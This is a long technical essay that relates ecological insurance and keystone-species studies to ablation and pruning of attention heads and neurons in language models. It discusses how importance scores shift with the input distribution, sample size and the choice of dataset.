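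Mixed plots produced 218.1 grams per square metre per year more than the single-species plots would predict. This is a large gain, since single-species plots averaged only 191.5 grams. Insurance effects accounted for 42.4 grams, or 19% of the gain. By the same accounting, insurance would explain the whole benefit of having both species in the wet and dry meadow. In the real grassland, a much larger contribution of 271.3 grams came from complementarity, which means that plants did better among other species than among their own kind. (These two contributions add up to more than the total because a third was negative.)

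The 19% includes only the rise in average productivity, not any benefit from steadier growth. It also depends on the conditions in the experiment. Almost all of the gain came from differences between years, and only about 2% of the total came from differences between the two nitrogen levels. Isbell and colleagues expect a larger figure for places that differ in more than fertiliser.

It is also unclear how much of the 19% was a response to changing conditions. Yarrow was the most dominant plant in the mixtures in the first year, but by the last year big bluestem, a tall prairie grass, was dominant by a wide margin. That fits the hypothesis, but newly planted grasslands change as they mature even in constant weather. Researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment with plantings in different years to separate the two explanations.

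Isbell, Calcagno and colleagues (2011), in *High plant diversity is needed to maintain ecosystem services*, asked instead how many species ever matter. They combined 17 grassland experiments covering 147 plant species and 557 contexts. A context was one function, such as plant growth or soil carbon, measured in one year, at one place and under one set of environmental treatments. For each context, they used a statistical procedure to select the species whose presence affected the function, and counted those that improved it.

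About 27% of the species improved the function in any one context, but 84% did so in at least one context. One grass, *Pascopyrum smithii*, helped in only 2% of its contexts, yet in one experiment in 2004 it increased soil carbon more than any other species. Another, *Eriochloa sericea*, had the smallest beneficial effect on plant growth in one set of irrigated plots but helped in 75% of its contexts. Someone who looked at only one context could easily have dismissed either plant.

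The 84% may partly reflect luck, because a species has more chances to pass by luck as the number of contexts grows. Suppose a species with no real effect passes 8% of the time. Over 20 independent contexts, it would have about an 81% chance of passing at least once. The lists of important species overlapped less when two contexts differed in more ways, which is better evidence that importance really varies. If the lists were mostly noise, their overlap shouldn't depend on whether two contexts differed only in year or also in place and function.

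### The pocket mouse that replaced the kangaroo rats

A species can also stop being redundant. The best evidence comes from a long experiment near Portal, Arizona, on kangaroo rats, the largest seed-eating rodents there. Since 1977, researchers have kept them out of some plots with fences whose holes are too small for them but let smaller rodents through.

For almost 20 years, the other rodents at the site provided little insurance against the loss of the kangaroo rats, because they left most of the food that the kangaroo rats would have eaten. Then, in 1995, a species of pocket mouse new to the site arrived. Ernest and Brown (2001), in *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization*, reported that it used most of the available food and made up almost completely for the missing kangaroo rats.

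The replacement didn't last. Diaz and Ernest (2021), in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, followed the plots until January 2020. They estimated how much energy each rodent used from its weight, and defined compensation as

(energy used by small rodents without kangaroo rats − energy used by small rodents with them) / energy used by kangaroo rats where present

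A value of 100% would mean that the smaller rodents fully replaced them. The averages for the three periods were:

| Period | Compensation | Total energy use without kangaroo rats, relative to control plots | Kangaroo rats' share of energy use on control plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 18% | 30% | 92% |
| 1997–2010 | 58% | 71% | about 70% |
| 2010–2020 | 28% | 50% | about 70% |

The pocket mouse was still at the site after 2010 but had become scarce, and no other small rodent took its place. Diaz and Ernest suggest that the site was never ideal for it, because it prefers shrubbier ground than kangaroo rats do. Its decline followed a period of poor plant growth, and two long droughts came afterwards. They can't tell which of these changes was responsible. A list of the species present would not have shown that compensation was about to halve.

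A removal may do little damage because the remaining members compensate or because the removed ones contributed little. Between 2010 and 2020, kangaroo rats used about 70 of every 100 units of energy that rodents used on control plots, and smaller rodents used the other 30. On plots without kangaroo rats, the smaller rodents used about 20 units more, or 50 in total. In the first period, the total on those plots was only 30, although compensation was not significantly lower then. Most of the difference arose because kangaroo rats used a smaller share of the energy by the later period, so there was less to replace when they were missing.

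### Insurance and statistical averaging

An ecosystem can also become steadier simply because many separate fluctuations average out. Suppose two species each have variance σ², and the correlation between them is r. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + r)/2

If the species fluctuate independently, r is 0 and the variance halves, even though neither species compensates for the other. Ecologists call this statistical averaging, or the portfolio effect, after the practice of spreading money over many investments. If one species does well exactly when the other does badly, as in the meadow, r is −1 and the variance disappears. If they always move together, r is 1 and having two species doesn't reduce the variance.

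Yachi and Loreau count any such steadying as insurance, but later researchers have tried to separate averaging from compensation, in which some species increase as others decline. *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics* supports averaging. *Multiple Stability Mechanisms Act Independently or in Concert*, which examined plant communities under clipping and fertiliser treatments, found that species fluctuating out of step with one another stabilised the communities mainly by making averaging more effective. The balance between the mechanisms also shifted with the treatments and over time.

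Averaging offers much less protection when something affects all the species at once. Imagine ten species that each fail one year in ten, independently of one another. All ten would fail together about once in ten billion years. Now add a severe drought that comes once in fifty years and kills them all. The risk of total failure in any year is now at least one in fifty, but there is about a two-in-three chance that twenty years of records would include no such drought, and those records would make the ten species look almost perfectly safe. Isbell and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of BioCON that insurance effects don't occur under conditions that no species in the community can tolerate.

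In *Biodiversity as insurance*, Loreau, Barbier and colleagues (2021) conclude that there is now strong evidence that diversity stabilises ecosystems. In their account, other species don't have to increase when one declines, because they also cushion the total if they decline less. But much of the theory covers fairly simple cases. The 1999 model, for example, deliberately ignored food webs, and Loreau and colleagues list multiple functions, feedbacks and complex interaction networks among the remaining problems.

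They also want ecologists to treat effects on the mean and on variability separately, because reducing variability can also lower the mean. Suppose nine years in ten are wet, and a farmer must choose the mix of A and B in advance. Planting only A yields 9.2 on average but 2 in a dry year. Planting half of each yields 6 every year. The mixture lowers the average harvest by about a third, which is worthwhile only if a yield of 2 would be ruinous.

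## How do the ecological ideas translate to a neural network?

In the meadow, the value of each plant depended on how often dry years come. The importance of a network component depends on how often each kind of input comes, and the arithmetic is the same. The other terms carry over as follows:

| Ecology | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Species | Component |
| Removal experiment | Ablation |
| Environment, such as wet and dry years | Input distribution |
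| Ecosystem function, such as plant growth | Measure of behaviour, such as loss |
| Community, the other species present | The other components still in place |

This mapping is an inference from the definitions in earlier sections, not a published scheme, but researchers have made related comparisons. In *What can ecosystems learn?*, Power, Watson and colleagues (2015) matched a neuron's activity with a species' population density, and a network's inputs with environmental conditions. (Daniel Power is not the Power who helped define keystone species.) They made the comparison in the opposite direction, to explain ecosystems using the theory of neural networks.

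In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed the word "keystone" for neurons. They ran language models on four prompts, covering general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual tasks, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of these neurons, or 0.0072% of the total, cut accuracy to zero on a benchmark for each of the four abilities. Zeroing 90 random neurons only lowered the general knowledge score from 71.3% to 70.6%.

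An ecological keystone has a large effect relative to its abundance, but it isn't obvious what abundance means for a neuron. If it means the share of all neurons, these 90 easily qualify as keystones. If it means the amount of activity, they are among the most abundant neurons in the model, so they resemble giant kelp more than sea stars. The community importance index therefore has no single equivalent in a network. The search required high activity on all four prompts, so it would have missed a neuron that matters only for code.

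### Two kinds of context

The importance of plant B changed with the weather, and the importance of whelks changed when the sea stars disappeared. Ecologists call both of these context dependence. Frühstückl (2025) points out in *Ecology in Context* that ecologists sometimes use "context" for everything about a location and sometimes for one factor that alters an interaction. They list both physical conditions, like temperature and soil, and biological ones, like which species are present.

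The two are hard to separate in nature because a drought changes both the soil and the list of species. In a network, an experimenter can choose the inputs and the components to remove independently. If R is the set of components already removed, the ablation effect from earlier becomes

effect(A, x, R) = loss on x without A or R − loss on x without R

In an ordinary ablation experiment, R is empty. (The separation is slightly less clean in models with experts, because the input also determines which experts run.)

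An index for microbes makes the community explicit in a similar way. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying keystone species in microbial communities using deep learning*, define the "keystoneness" of species i in a community s as

K(i, s) = d × (1 − pᵢ)

Here d is the difference between the community's make-up after the removal and what it would be if the other species kept their relative proportions. The second factor gives more weight to rare species, since pᵢ is the species' share of the community. Nobody can remove one species at a time from the human gut, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on samples from a habitat and used it to predict the effect of each removal. Under their index, a species can be a keystone in one person's gut but not in another's. The index has no term for the physical environment, because all the samples come from one kind of habitat. Importance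 scores for network components usually have the opposite gap, since researchers may name the dataset but assume that every other component is in place.

Both kinds of context can matter at once. Suppose either of two heads, C and D, can supply some information that the model needs for code but not for prose. These are the costs of removing C, in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural:

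| | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| D in place | 0 | 0 |
| D already removed | 0 | 1.00 |

While D is in place, C's score is zero on every mixture of prose and code, so testing on more text won't reveal what C can do. Removing more heads won't reveal it either if the test text is all prose. Backup heads in real models follow this pattern less exactly.

### Changing the mix of inputs

When R stays the same, it is often possible to calculate how a score will change with the mix of inputs. Suppose a distribution D consists of several domains, such as prose and code, and domain k makes up a share wₖ of it. An average over the whole is the weighted sum of the averages over the parts, so

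importance(A, D) = w₁ · importance(A, D₁) + w₂ · importance(A, D₂) + …

This reweighting rule follows from the definition of importance as an average, so it holds however the network works and whether or not it resembles an ecosystem.

Take two heads in an invented model. Removing head A costs 0.10 nats on both prose and code. Removing head B costs nothing on prose and 1.00 nats on code. With 5% code, B's score is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05. Other mixtures give:

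| Share of code | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With no change to either head, A ranks higher when less than 10% of the inputs are code, and B ranks higher when more than 10% are. An engineer who measured importance with 5% code and had to delete one head would delete B. If half the inputs later turned out to be code, that deletion would raise the average loss by 0.50 nats, while deleting A would have raised it by 0.10. On code, the loss would rise by 1.00 nats, which means the probability of the right token would typically fall by a factor of about 2.7.

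The rule works only if removing the component means the same thing in every domain. Zero ablation meets this condition, but the mean, resample and optimal methods, as Li and Janson define them, all take their replacement values from D. Like the language detector described earlier, a component that outputs 0 on all prose and 1 on all code is unchanged by mean ablation on either kind of text alone, so the rule would predict a score of zero for every mixture. But with equal amounts of prose and code, the replacement is 0.5, which doesn't match the component's output on any input and may seriously hurt performance.

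With optimal ablation, the weighted sum is a lower limit, because the single constant used for the whole mixture can't do better on any domain than the constant chosen for that domain alone. The simplest remedy for all three methods is to fix the replacement value, or the pool it is drawn from, before comparing domains.

The measure of behaviour must also be an average over inputs. Loss and accuracy are averages, but perplexity isn't, because it is the exponential of an average loss. The shares must use the same unit as that average. If code files are longer than prose documents, code that makes up 5% of documents may make up much more than 5% of tokens.

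Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study how to apply an experimental result to a population that can only be observed. They complain that researchers usually list threats to this step but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it. The reweighting rule assumes that the average effect within each domain stays the same. If it does, counting how often each domain occurs in the new inputs is enough, and the ablation doesn't need to be repeated on them. The assumption can easily fail when the domains are broad. For example, "code" might have been mostly Python during the measurement and mostly database queries later.

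### How much can a score rise?

Often nobody knows the future mix, but it may be possible to put a limit on how much it will differ. Let U be the distribution in use, and let ratio(x) be the frequency of input x in U divided by its frequency in D. As long as every input in U also occurs in D,

importance(A, U) = average of ratio(x) × effect(A, x) over inputs x drawn from D

If no ratio is greater than r and no effect is negative, then importance(A, U) is at most r times importance(A, D). When code goes from 5% to 50% of the inputs, its ratio is 10 and the ratio for prose is about 0.53, so r is 10. Head B's score reaches this bound, rising from 0.05 to 0.50, because all of B's importance comes from code, the input type whose frequency grew most. Head A's score stays at 0.10, although the bound allows it to reach 1.00.

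The bound can fail when some effects are negative. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.95 nats on code but lowers it by 0.05 on prose, the head scores exactly zero with 5% code because the two effects cancel. With 50% code it scores 0.45, which is more than any multiple of zero. Averaging only the positive effects solves the problem. That average is 0.0475 with 5% code, and ten times this is 0.475, a valid upper limit on the score with 50% code.

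If the measurement included no code, no finite r would cover a shift to code, so the bound would be useless. Someone who removes plant B only in wet years has the same problem. A measured score of zero can't be scaled up to estimate importance in conditions that weren't measured.

### What a small sample can miss

A kind of input can also be present in D but missing from the sample, because researchers measure importance on a limited number of inputs. Suppose ablating a component has no effect on any of n independent inputs. If a fraction f of all inputs would have shown an effect, the chance of missing them all is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

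f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. With 128 inputs, the number of sequences in the standard Wanda calibration, the limit f is 2.3%. If more than 2.3% of inputs depended on the component, over 95% of samples of this size would include at least one of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs.

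This limits how often an effect occurs, but not how large it is. If importance is measured by accuracy, removing a component can lose at most one right answer per input, so its true importance on D is at most 2.3 percentage points. Loss has no such upper limit, so a component with a very large effect on 1% of inputs could still have a substantial average score.

The inputs must also be independent. Passages from the same document tend to share a topic, so a hundred passages from one novel are much less informative than a hundred from different sources. Testing many components also makes it more likely that the sample will miss the effect of at least one. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered on a different 2.3% of inputs, about seven would show no effect in a sample of 128.

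### Why scores differ between datasets

A component may score 0.03 on one dataset and 0.07 on another. Ecologists face a similar problem when their results differ between sites. *Context matters in biological invasions*, from the invasion biology research centre C∙I∙B, summarises a paper that lists four possible causes: a real interaction with local conditions, a hidden confounding factor, the statistics, and differences in method. In one example of a real interaction, giant bamboo in Japan is more common under dense tree cover in cold regions but less common under it in warm ones.

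With a neural network, the experimenter can rule out differences in method by using the same replacement value and the same measure of behaviour on both datasets. That leaves three reasons for different scores.

- The mix of inputs differs. Both datasets contain prose and code, but in different proportions.
- The computation differs. The model uses different components for what looks like the same task.
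- The estimates are noisy. Two samples from the same distribution also give different scores.

Sampling noise alone could explain head B's scores of 0.03 and 0.07. If 5% of inputs are code, a sample of 128 contains 6.4 code inputs on average, but one sample might have 4 and another 9. Head B would score 0.03 on the first and 0.07 on the second, although its true score is 0.05.

These explanations need different checks. Measuring again on fresh samples from each dataset shows how large the noise is. Scoring each domain separately and reweighting to a common mix should remove a difference in proportions. If a gap larger than the noise remains, the component probably does different work on the two datasets. The line between a difference in work and a difference in mix is partly a choice. The component's effect on any exact input is fixed, so a fine enough division of the inputs would turn every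 real difference into a difference in mix. Domains are useful when they are coarse enough that people can count them in practice.

The distinction matters even more for circuits, the subsets of components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a copying task and varied only how common the words were. The circuits they extracted for rare and common words contained different connections, but the connections specific to one set of words generally worked for the others too, so the differences did not necessarily reflect different computations. They also got different circuits when they repeated the extraction with new words from the same frequency range.

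To check that their method could detect different computations, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. The same extraction method then found circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their connections. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although that result covers only whole components and their connections, not finer differences inside a component.

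### Where the comparison breaks down

A trained network's weights stay fixed unless somebody trains it further, so a frozen network has no equivalent of the whelks that multiplied after Paine removed the sea stars, or of the pocket mouse that arrived at Portal. Ablating a component may change how later components behave, because they receive different values, but this happens within a single run, and restoring the component restores the original behaviour.

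Some artificial networks can regrow. In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami evolved small networks that develop from a program, somewhat as an animal does, and can grow back to working order after severe damage. Ordinary language models can't do this. Their closest equivalent is further training after pruning, which lets the remaining weights adjust.

Ablating a component can also be controlled much more precisely than removing a species, because an experimenter can run the network on exactly the same input with and without the component, as many times as needed. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, list this precision among the advantages over research on brains, along with complete knowledge of the connections and the training history. Paine's cleared stretch of shore and his control were never identical,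 and ecologists need replicate plots partly to separate the effect of a removal from chance differences between places. That problem almost disappears for a network, and the main uncertainty is whether the test inputs represent the ones it will receive later.

Species and network components also develop differently. Nothing requires a species to increase plant growth or any other function that ecologists measure, and a species that reduces plant growth can thrive. Power, Watson and colleagues call this a deficit in their analogy, because learning mechanisms organise a neural network for a purpose and natural selection doesn't organise a community for one. A language model's training adjusts every weight to reduce the loss, so it would tend to change a component that usually made predictions worse on the training data.

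Competition does occur during training. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied small networks learning to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. These networks represent the numbers as points on circles. Many circles are faintly present at the start, but usually only three to five survive. The stronger a circle is at the start, the more likely it is to survive. Networks with more room to represent each number kept more circles. Ding and colleagues suggest that this redundancy might make a network more robust. But a network may need several of its circles. A network left with only one couldn't do the sums, with two its loss was still high, and it took three to bring the loss close to zero.

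Running a trained network doesn't change its weights, so it neither adds nor removes reserves. This can be an advantage over the meadow, where plant B has to survive the wet years or recolonise before it can help in a dry one. A head that is useful only for Polish legal letters will still be there after the model has processed a million English web pages, unless somebody prunes it. But if training didn't produce such a head, running the model on a thousand Polish letters won't either. The insurance hypothesis is a reason to look for such reserves in a network, but it doesn't justify assuming that they exist.

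Degeneracy, a related idea that some biologists use, may fit networks better than redundancy. *Degeneracy* (2009) defines it as having different parts that can do similar work under some conditions but have distinct roles under others. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their interchangeable circuits to degeneracy. Degenerate parts have what ecologists call response diversity, which exact copies lack.

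Showing that two parts or two networks differ in structure is not enough to establish this. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) discusses a method by Huang and colleagues that compares separately trained networks by their weights, by their activity, and by how much their errors differ on unfamiliar inputs. Only the comparison of errors tests equivalent solutions under conditions they weren't optimised for. Similarly, to find out whether heads that look interchangeable on the calibration text could cover for one another after the input shifts, an experimenter has to ablate them on the other kinds of input.

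## Do the same heads and neurons matter on different inputs?

In the last section's invented example, one head mattered equally on prose and code, and another mattered only on code. Trained models contain components of both kinds. Counting each kind is harder, partly because many experiments have compared fairly similar inputs.

### Early evidence from translation and BERT

In an early comparison, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads one at a time in a model that translated English into French and in a version of the language model BERT that judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. Language models were much smaller then, and researchers usually trained or adapted each one for a single task. The translation model had 96 heads in the part that processes the English sentence. Zeroing a head made a statistically significant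 difference to translation quality for only 8 of them, and in four of those cases the quality improved.

These results came from small test sets, so Michel and colleagues repeated the ablations for each model on a second set with a different kind of text. In both models, the effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two sets. The heads with the largest effects on one set also tended to have the largest effects on the other, and Michel and colleagues concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important.

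A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one set account for only a quarter of the variance in the effects on the other. The true correlation is probably higher, because most heads had effects too small to tell from zero, and noise lowers a correlation. But the task stayed the same in each comparison, so the result supports stability when the style of text changes, which is a much weaker claim than stability across everything a current model does. A model that only translates English into French also has less use for specialised heads than one trained on prose, code and dozens of languages.

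To prune many heads at once, they used a gradient-based score that took less computation, and averaged its absolute value over the inputs. They found that taking the absolute value was crucial, because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise have cancelled out. With this score, they could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance noticeably fell.

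### Heads that switch off

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds up their value vectors (the information it can copy) in those proportions. The weights must sum to 1, so a head can't ignore every token, but it can contribute almost nothing by putting nearly all the weight on the first token of the text, as many heads do. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and its value vector in these heads is usually tiny. If a head puts 95% of its weight on a vector of length 0.01 and spreads the rest over vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most about 0.06.

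In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head dormant on a token when it adds very little to the residual stream there, and active when it adds a lot. They first studied this in a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text. Most characters in the text were drawn from a fixed table of probabilities that depended only on the previous character. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was a copy of the one just before the trigger.

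The trained model's attention head did the copying and was dormant elsewhere. Zeroing it made the copying worse than random guessing but did not affect the other predictions. Zeroing the feed-forward block made the other predictions almost random, while the copying stayed well above chance.

Guo and colleagues' analysis of training suggests why heads become dormant. When the rest of the model already predicts the next token well, anything the head copies from earlier tokens makes the prediction worse. Training then shifts the head's attention towards the first token and shrinks that token's value vector, and each change reinforces the other. When they replaced the function that forces attention weights to sum to 1, the small model no longer developed attention sinks.

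They then found a similar head in Llama-2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero), which is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Zeroing its output substantially increased the loss on GitHub samples but barely changed it on Wikipedia samples. This head is a real counterpart to the invented head B, and an engineer who measured importance only on Wikipedia would delete it. Many other heads also depended on context, but Guo and colleagues chose this one because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret, so a typical head may not divide its inputs as neatly.

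### How many heads are inactive at once?

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tried to count inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared 12 measures of inactivity, made up of six quantities, each used both as it stands and relative to the other heads in the layer:

- the average weight on the first token
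- how concentrated the attention weights are
- the size of the first token's value vector
- the average size of all the value vectors
- the size of the head's output at the last token
- the average size of its output over all tokens

For each test question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, they zeroed the heads that a measure flagged as inactive on that question and checked the model's answer. With the best measure for each model, they could zero 12.18% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, compared with 4.61% using only the attention weight on the first token. The 12.18% figure is slightly inflated because they picked the best measure for each model after seeing the results, but the average size of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best measure in 8 of the 14 models. Heavy attention to the first token, called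 an attention sink, is therefore an unreliable sign that a head is doing nothing.

An engineer also couldn't safely delete 12% of the heads permanently based on this figure, because the zeroed heads could change with every question. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and 120 are inactive on each question. The engineer can delete those 120 if they are always the same ones, but if they differ each time, every head may be needed for some question.

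Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared results across datasets in one of the OLMo 2 models. They set each measure to flag 15% of heads on MMLU, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and WinoGrande (a test of pronouns). With the first-token measure, the flagged heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, including over 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, many were in early layers, including over half of the heads in layer 3. With the output-size measure, the flagged heads were distributed across layers in a similar way on all three tests.

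They describe the output-size measure as dataset-agnostic, but a layer can have the same number of inactive heads on two datasets without the same heads being inactive. All three tests also consist of English multiple-choice questions, so they differ less from each other than Wikipedia and GitHub do.

### Other tasks and languages

The differences can be much larger when the inputs change more. *Retrieval heads* find relevant information in the prompt and copy it. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares removing 50 retrieval heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with removing 50 random heads. The maths scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the reading scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

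| Test | Intact model | Without 50 random heads | Without 50 retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four languages | 60.7 | 42.0 | 13.1 |
| Maths in English | 73.2 | 67.2 | 20.8 |
| Maths in Swahili | 48.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| Reading, average of three languages | 31.7 | 30.2 | 23.5 |

The retrieval heads matter for both tasks, but removing them lowers the maths score by 78% and the reading score by only 26%. Removing the random heads lowers the score by 6 points in English maths and 34 in Swahili maths, so a test in English alone would make them look almost redundant. Perhaps the model has less redundancy in a language it is worse at. If so, a head can become more important on new inputs without being specialised for them, because the rest of the model compensates less well for its removal.

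Other comparisons find that the important heads depend on the inputs. *Focusing on Language* (2025) scores the heads of three models separately for several languages, using Wikipedia text, and finds that a small subset of heads has most of the importance for each language. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) looks at induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. On the question-answering dataset CoQA, their overlap with the most important components was 16.66% in GPT-2 small and 4.34% in Llama-2-7B. The overlap also seemed to depend on the particular model and dataset, so the general type of task was not enough to predict how much induction heads would be involved.

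### How far do neurons move in the rankings?

A transformer has far more neurons than heads, so it is easier to compare their rankings statistically. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, ranked the feed-forward neurons in each layer by an importance score computed from their activations on a calibration set. They then repeated this with a second set and calculated each neuron's rank drift:

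d = |rank on A − rank on B| / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron that keeps its rank has a drift of 0, and one that goes from first to last has a drift of 1. A feed-forward layer of LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 neurons, so a neuron that ranks 1,000th on one corpus and 6,000th on another has a drift of about 0.45.

The median rank correlation in neuron importance was 0.98 when both calibration sets were samples of the same corpus, but 0.62 when one came from Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) and the other from Wall Street Journal articles (PTB). Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the change in ranking between the two corpora. Some neurons' ranks barely changed, while others changed a lot. Both corpora consist of edited English prose, so a switch to code or another language might well change the rankings more.

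The neurons' effects on the model's predictions may have changed less than their ranks did, because neurons with nearly equal scores can move many places in the ranking when their scores change only slightly. The scores also come from activations, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how the loss changed when they removed a head.

Liu and colleagues used rank drift to design a pruning method with three steps:

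1. Sort the neurons in each layer into groups with similar weights and similar drift, so that neurons compete mainly with others that behave alike.
2. Find groups with high drift whose scores on the main corpus are not especially high. Score these groups on whichever corpus gives the more repeatable ranking.
3. Learn how much of each group to prune, using the model's performance on both corpora, while keeping to a fixed total.

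They compared this with an existing method, FLAP, by removing half of LLaMA2-7B without retraining the remaining weights. The accuracy column shows the average score on seven tests of common sense and general reasoning.

| Model | WikiText2 perplexity | PTB perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 12.19 | 48.35 | 62.91% |
| Pruned with FLAP | 42.81 | 152.49 | 41.52% |
| Pruned with GPrune-LLM, using FLAP scores | 37.02 | 125.41 | 46.40% |

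Adding a second corpus was not enough to produce the improvement. When Liu and colleagues averaged FLAP's scores over the two corpora, or pooled the texts, perplexity on PTB improved but average accuracy fell slightly, to just under 41%. A broader calibration set helps only if it is more like the inputs the model receives later, and adding financial news may not make it more like questions about everyday situations.

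Rank drift accounts for only part of the improvement. About 70% of the gain came from learning how much to prune from each group, which doesn't rely on rank drift. This step raised accuracy to 44.92% even when the groups were arbitrary and of equal size. Sorting neurons by behaviour raised it to 45.18%, and re-scoring the unreliable groups raised it to 46.40%.

### Does this throw away the specialists?

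Liu and colleagues divided the groups into fifths by average drift. In the fifth with the most drift, GPrune-LLM kept 34.9% of neurons, compared with 43.7% for FLAP. In each of the other fifths, GPrune-LLM kept 2.3 to 7.4 percentage points more than FLAP.

This looks like the opposite of what the insurance hypothesis implies. Plant B would have a high drift between wet and dry years, yet the meadow depends on it in a drought. A neuron that ranks near the top on financial news and near the bottom on Wikipedia could be similar.

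GPrune-LLM partly protects such neurons, because the second step can score them on the corpus where their ranking is more reliable, and the third uses performance on both corpora. Perplexity on PTB also improved relative to FLAP, so the improvement on the first corpus didn't come with worse results on the second. Cutting more of the drifting neurons seems to have been reasonable for the kinds of English text in these tests.

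This does not protect neurons that specialize in other inputs. A neuron that matters only for code would probably rank low on both Wikipedia and the Wall Street Journal, so its drift would be close to zero and it would look consistently useless. Low drift can therefore mean either that a neuron is useful on both corpora or that neither corpus contains the inputs on which it matters. The seven accuracy tests would not reveal the loss of a neuron used only for code, because none of them involves programming.

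High drift isn't a good sign of insurance value either. In Yachi and Loreau's model, a species is valuable as insurance if it could outperform the others under some conditions. A neuron that moves from the bottom of the ranking to the middle drifts a lot but is never among the best. An engineer who wanted insurance could instead protect any neuron that scores very high on at least one corpus, whatever its average. That would use up part of the budget, and it would make sense only if inputs like those in that corpus were likely to occur, or if failing on them would be especially harmful.

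### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues looked instead for neurons that matter on every kind of input. As described earlier, zeroing just 90 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut accuracy to zero on benchmarks for general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

To find them, Ji and colleagues had the model write a full answer to one prompt of each type and averaged each neuron's absolute activation over the answer's tokens. (They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers, so the model has about 1.25 million.) Within each block, they kept only the neurons that were in the most active fraction for each of the four prompts. They ranked these neurons by activity and zeroed a growing share of them, starting with the most active, looking for the point where performance collapsed.

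The collapse therefore results partly from how they chose the size of the set, but the set is surprisingly small. Zeroing a random 1% of neurons cut the general knowledge score from 71.3% to 49.7%, and it took about 10% to bring all four scores to zero. Removing the keystone neurons also did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons with unusually large weights, which left the general knowledge score at 67.6%.

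Ji and colleagues also replaced each keystone neuron's activation with its average over the detection prompts, and all four scores still fell to zero. So the model depends on these activations varying from token to token, even though they vary unusually little relative to their size. These neurons do more than supply a constant that later layers rely on, unlike the component described earlier that outputs 50 on every input.

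However, these experiments removed the neurons as a group. Removing several components together can do much more damage than the sum of the separate removals, as Kousar and Zia found for blocks in image classifiers. The collapse therefore doesn't show that any one of the 90 neurons is critical on its own.

### Are they the same neurons on every input?

Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five groups of prompts that shared no questions. For each pair of groups, they divided the number of neurons found in both by the number found in at least one. The average ranged from 73.77% to 97.41% across the models. It was highest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where each search found 90 neurons and two searches typically differed by only about one.

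They take this as evidence that the set is intrinsic to the model and doesn't depend on the prompts. But every group contained the same four types of task, taken from the same four benchmarks. The multilingual prompt in all five groups was a short arithmetic problem in Chinese. Comparing these groups is more like comparing two samples from Wikipedia than comparing Wikipedia with another corpus, and GPrune-LLM's results show that those two comparisons can give very different answers. A stronger test would be to run the search on legal letters, poetry and database queries and check whether it finds the same neurons.

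The detection prompts came from the same benchmarks that showed the collapse, so ordinary text is a more independent test. Results on ordinary text differ between the models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, rose from 11.78 to 522, so the removal severely damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, even though all four accuracy scores fell to zero.

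That is an increase in loss of about 0.22 nats, so the probability of the right token typically fell by about a fifth. Removing the same number of random neurons from Qwen3-8B raised the loss by about 0.09 nats. So on web text, removing the keystone neurons raised the loss only about 2.5 times as much as removing one random set, although on the benchmarks it seemed to turn a capable model into a useless one.

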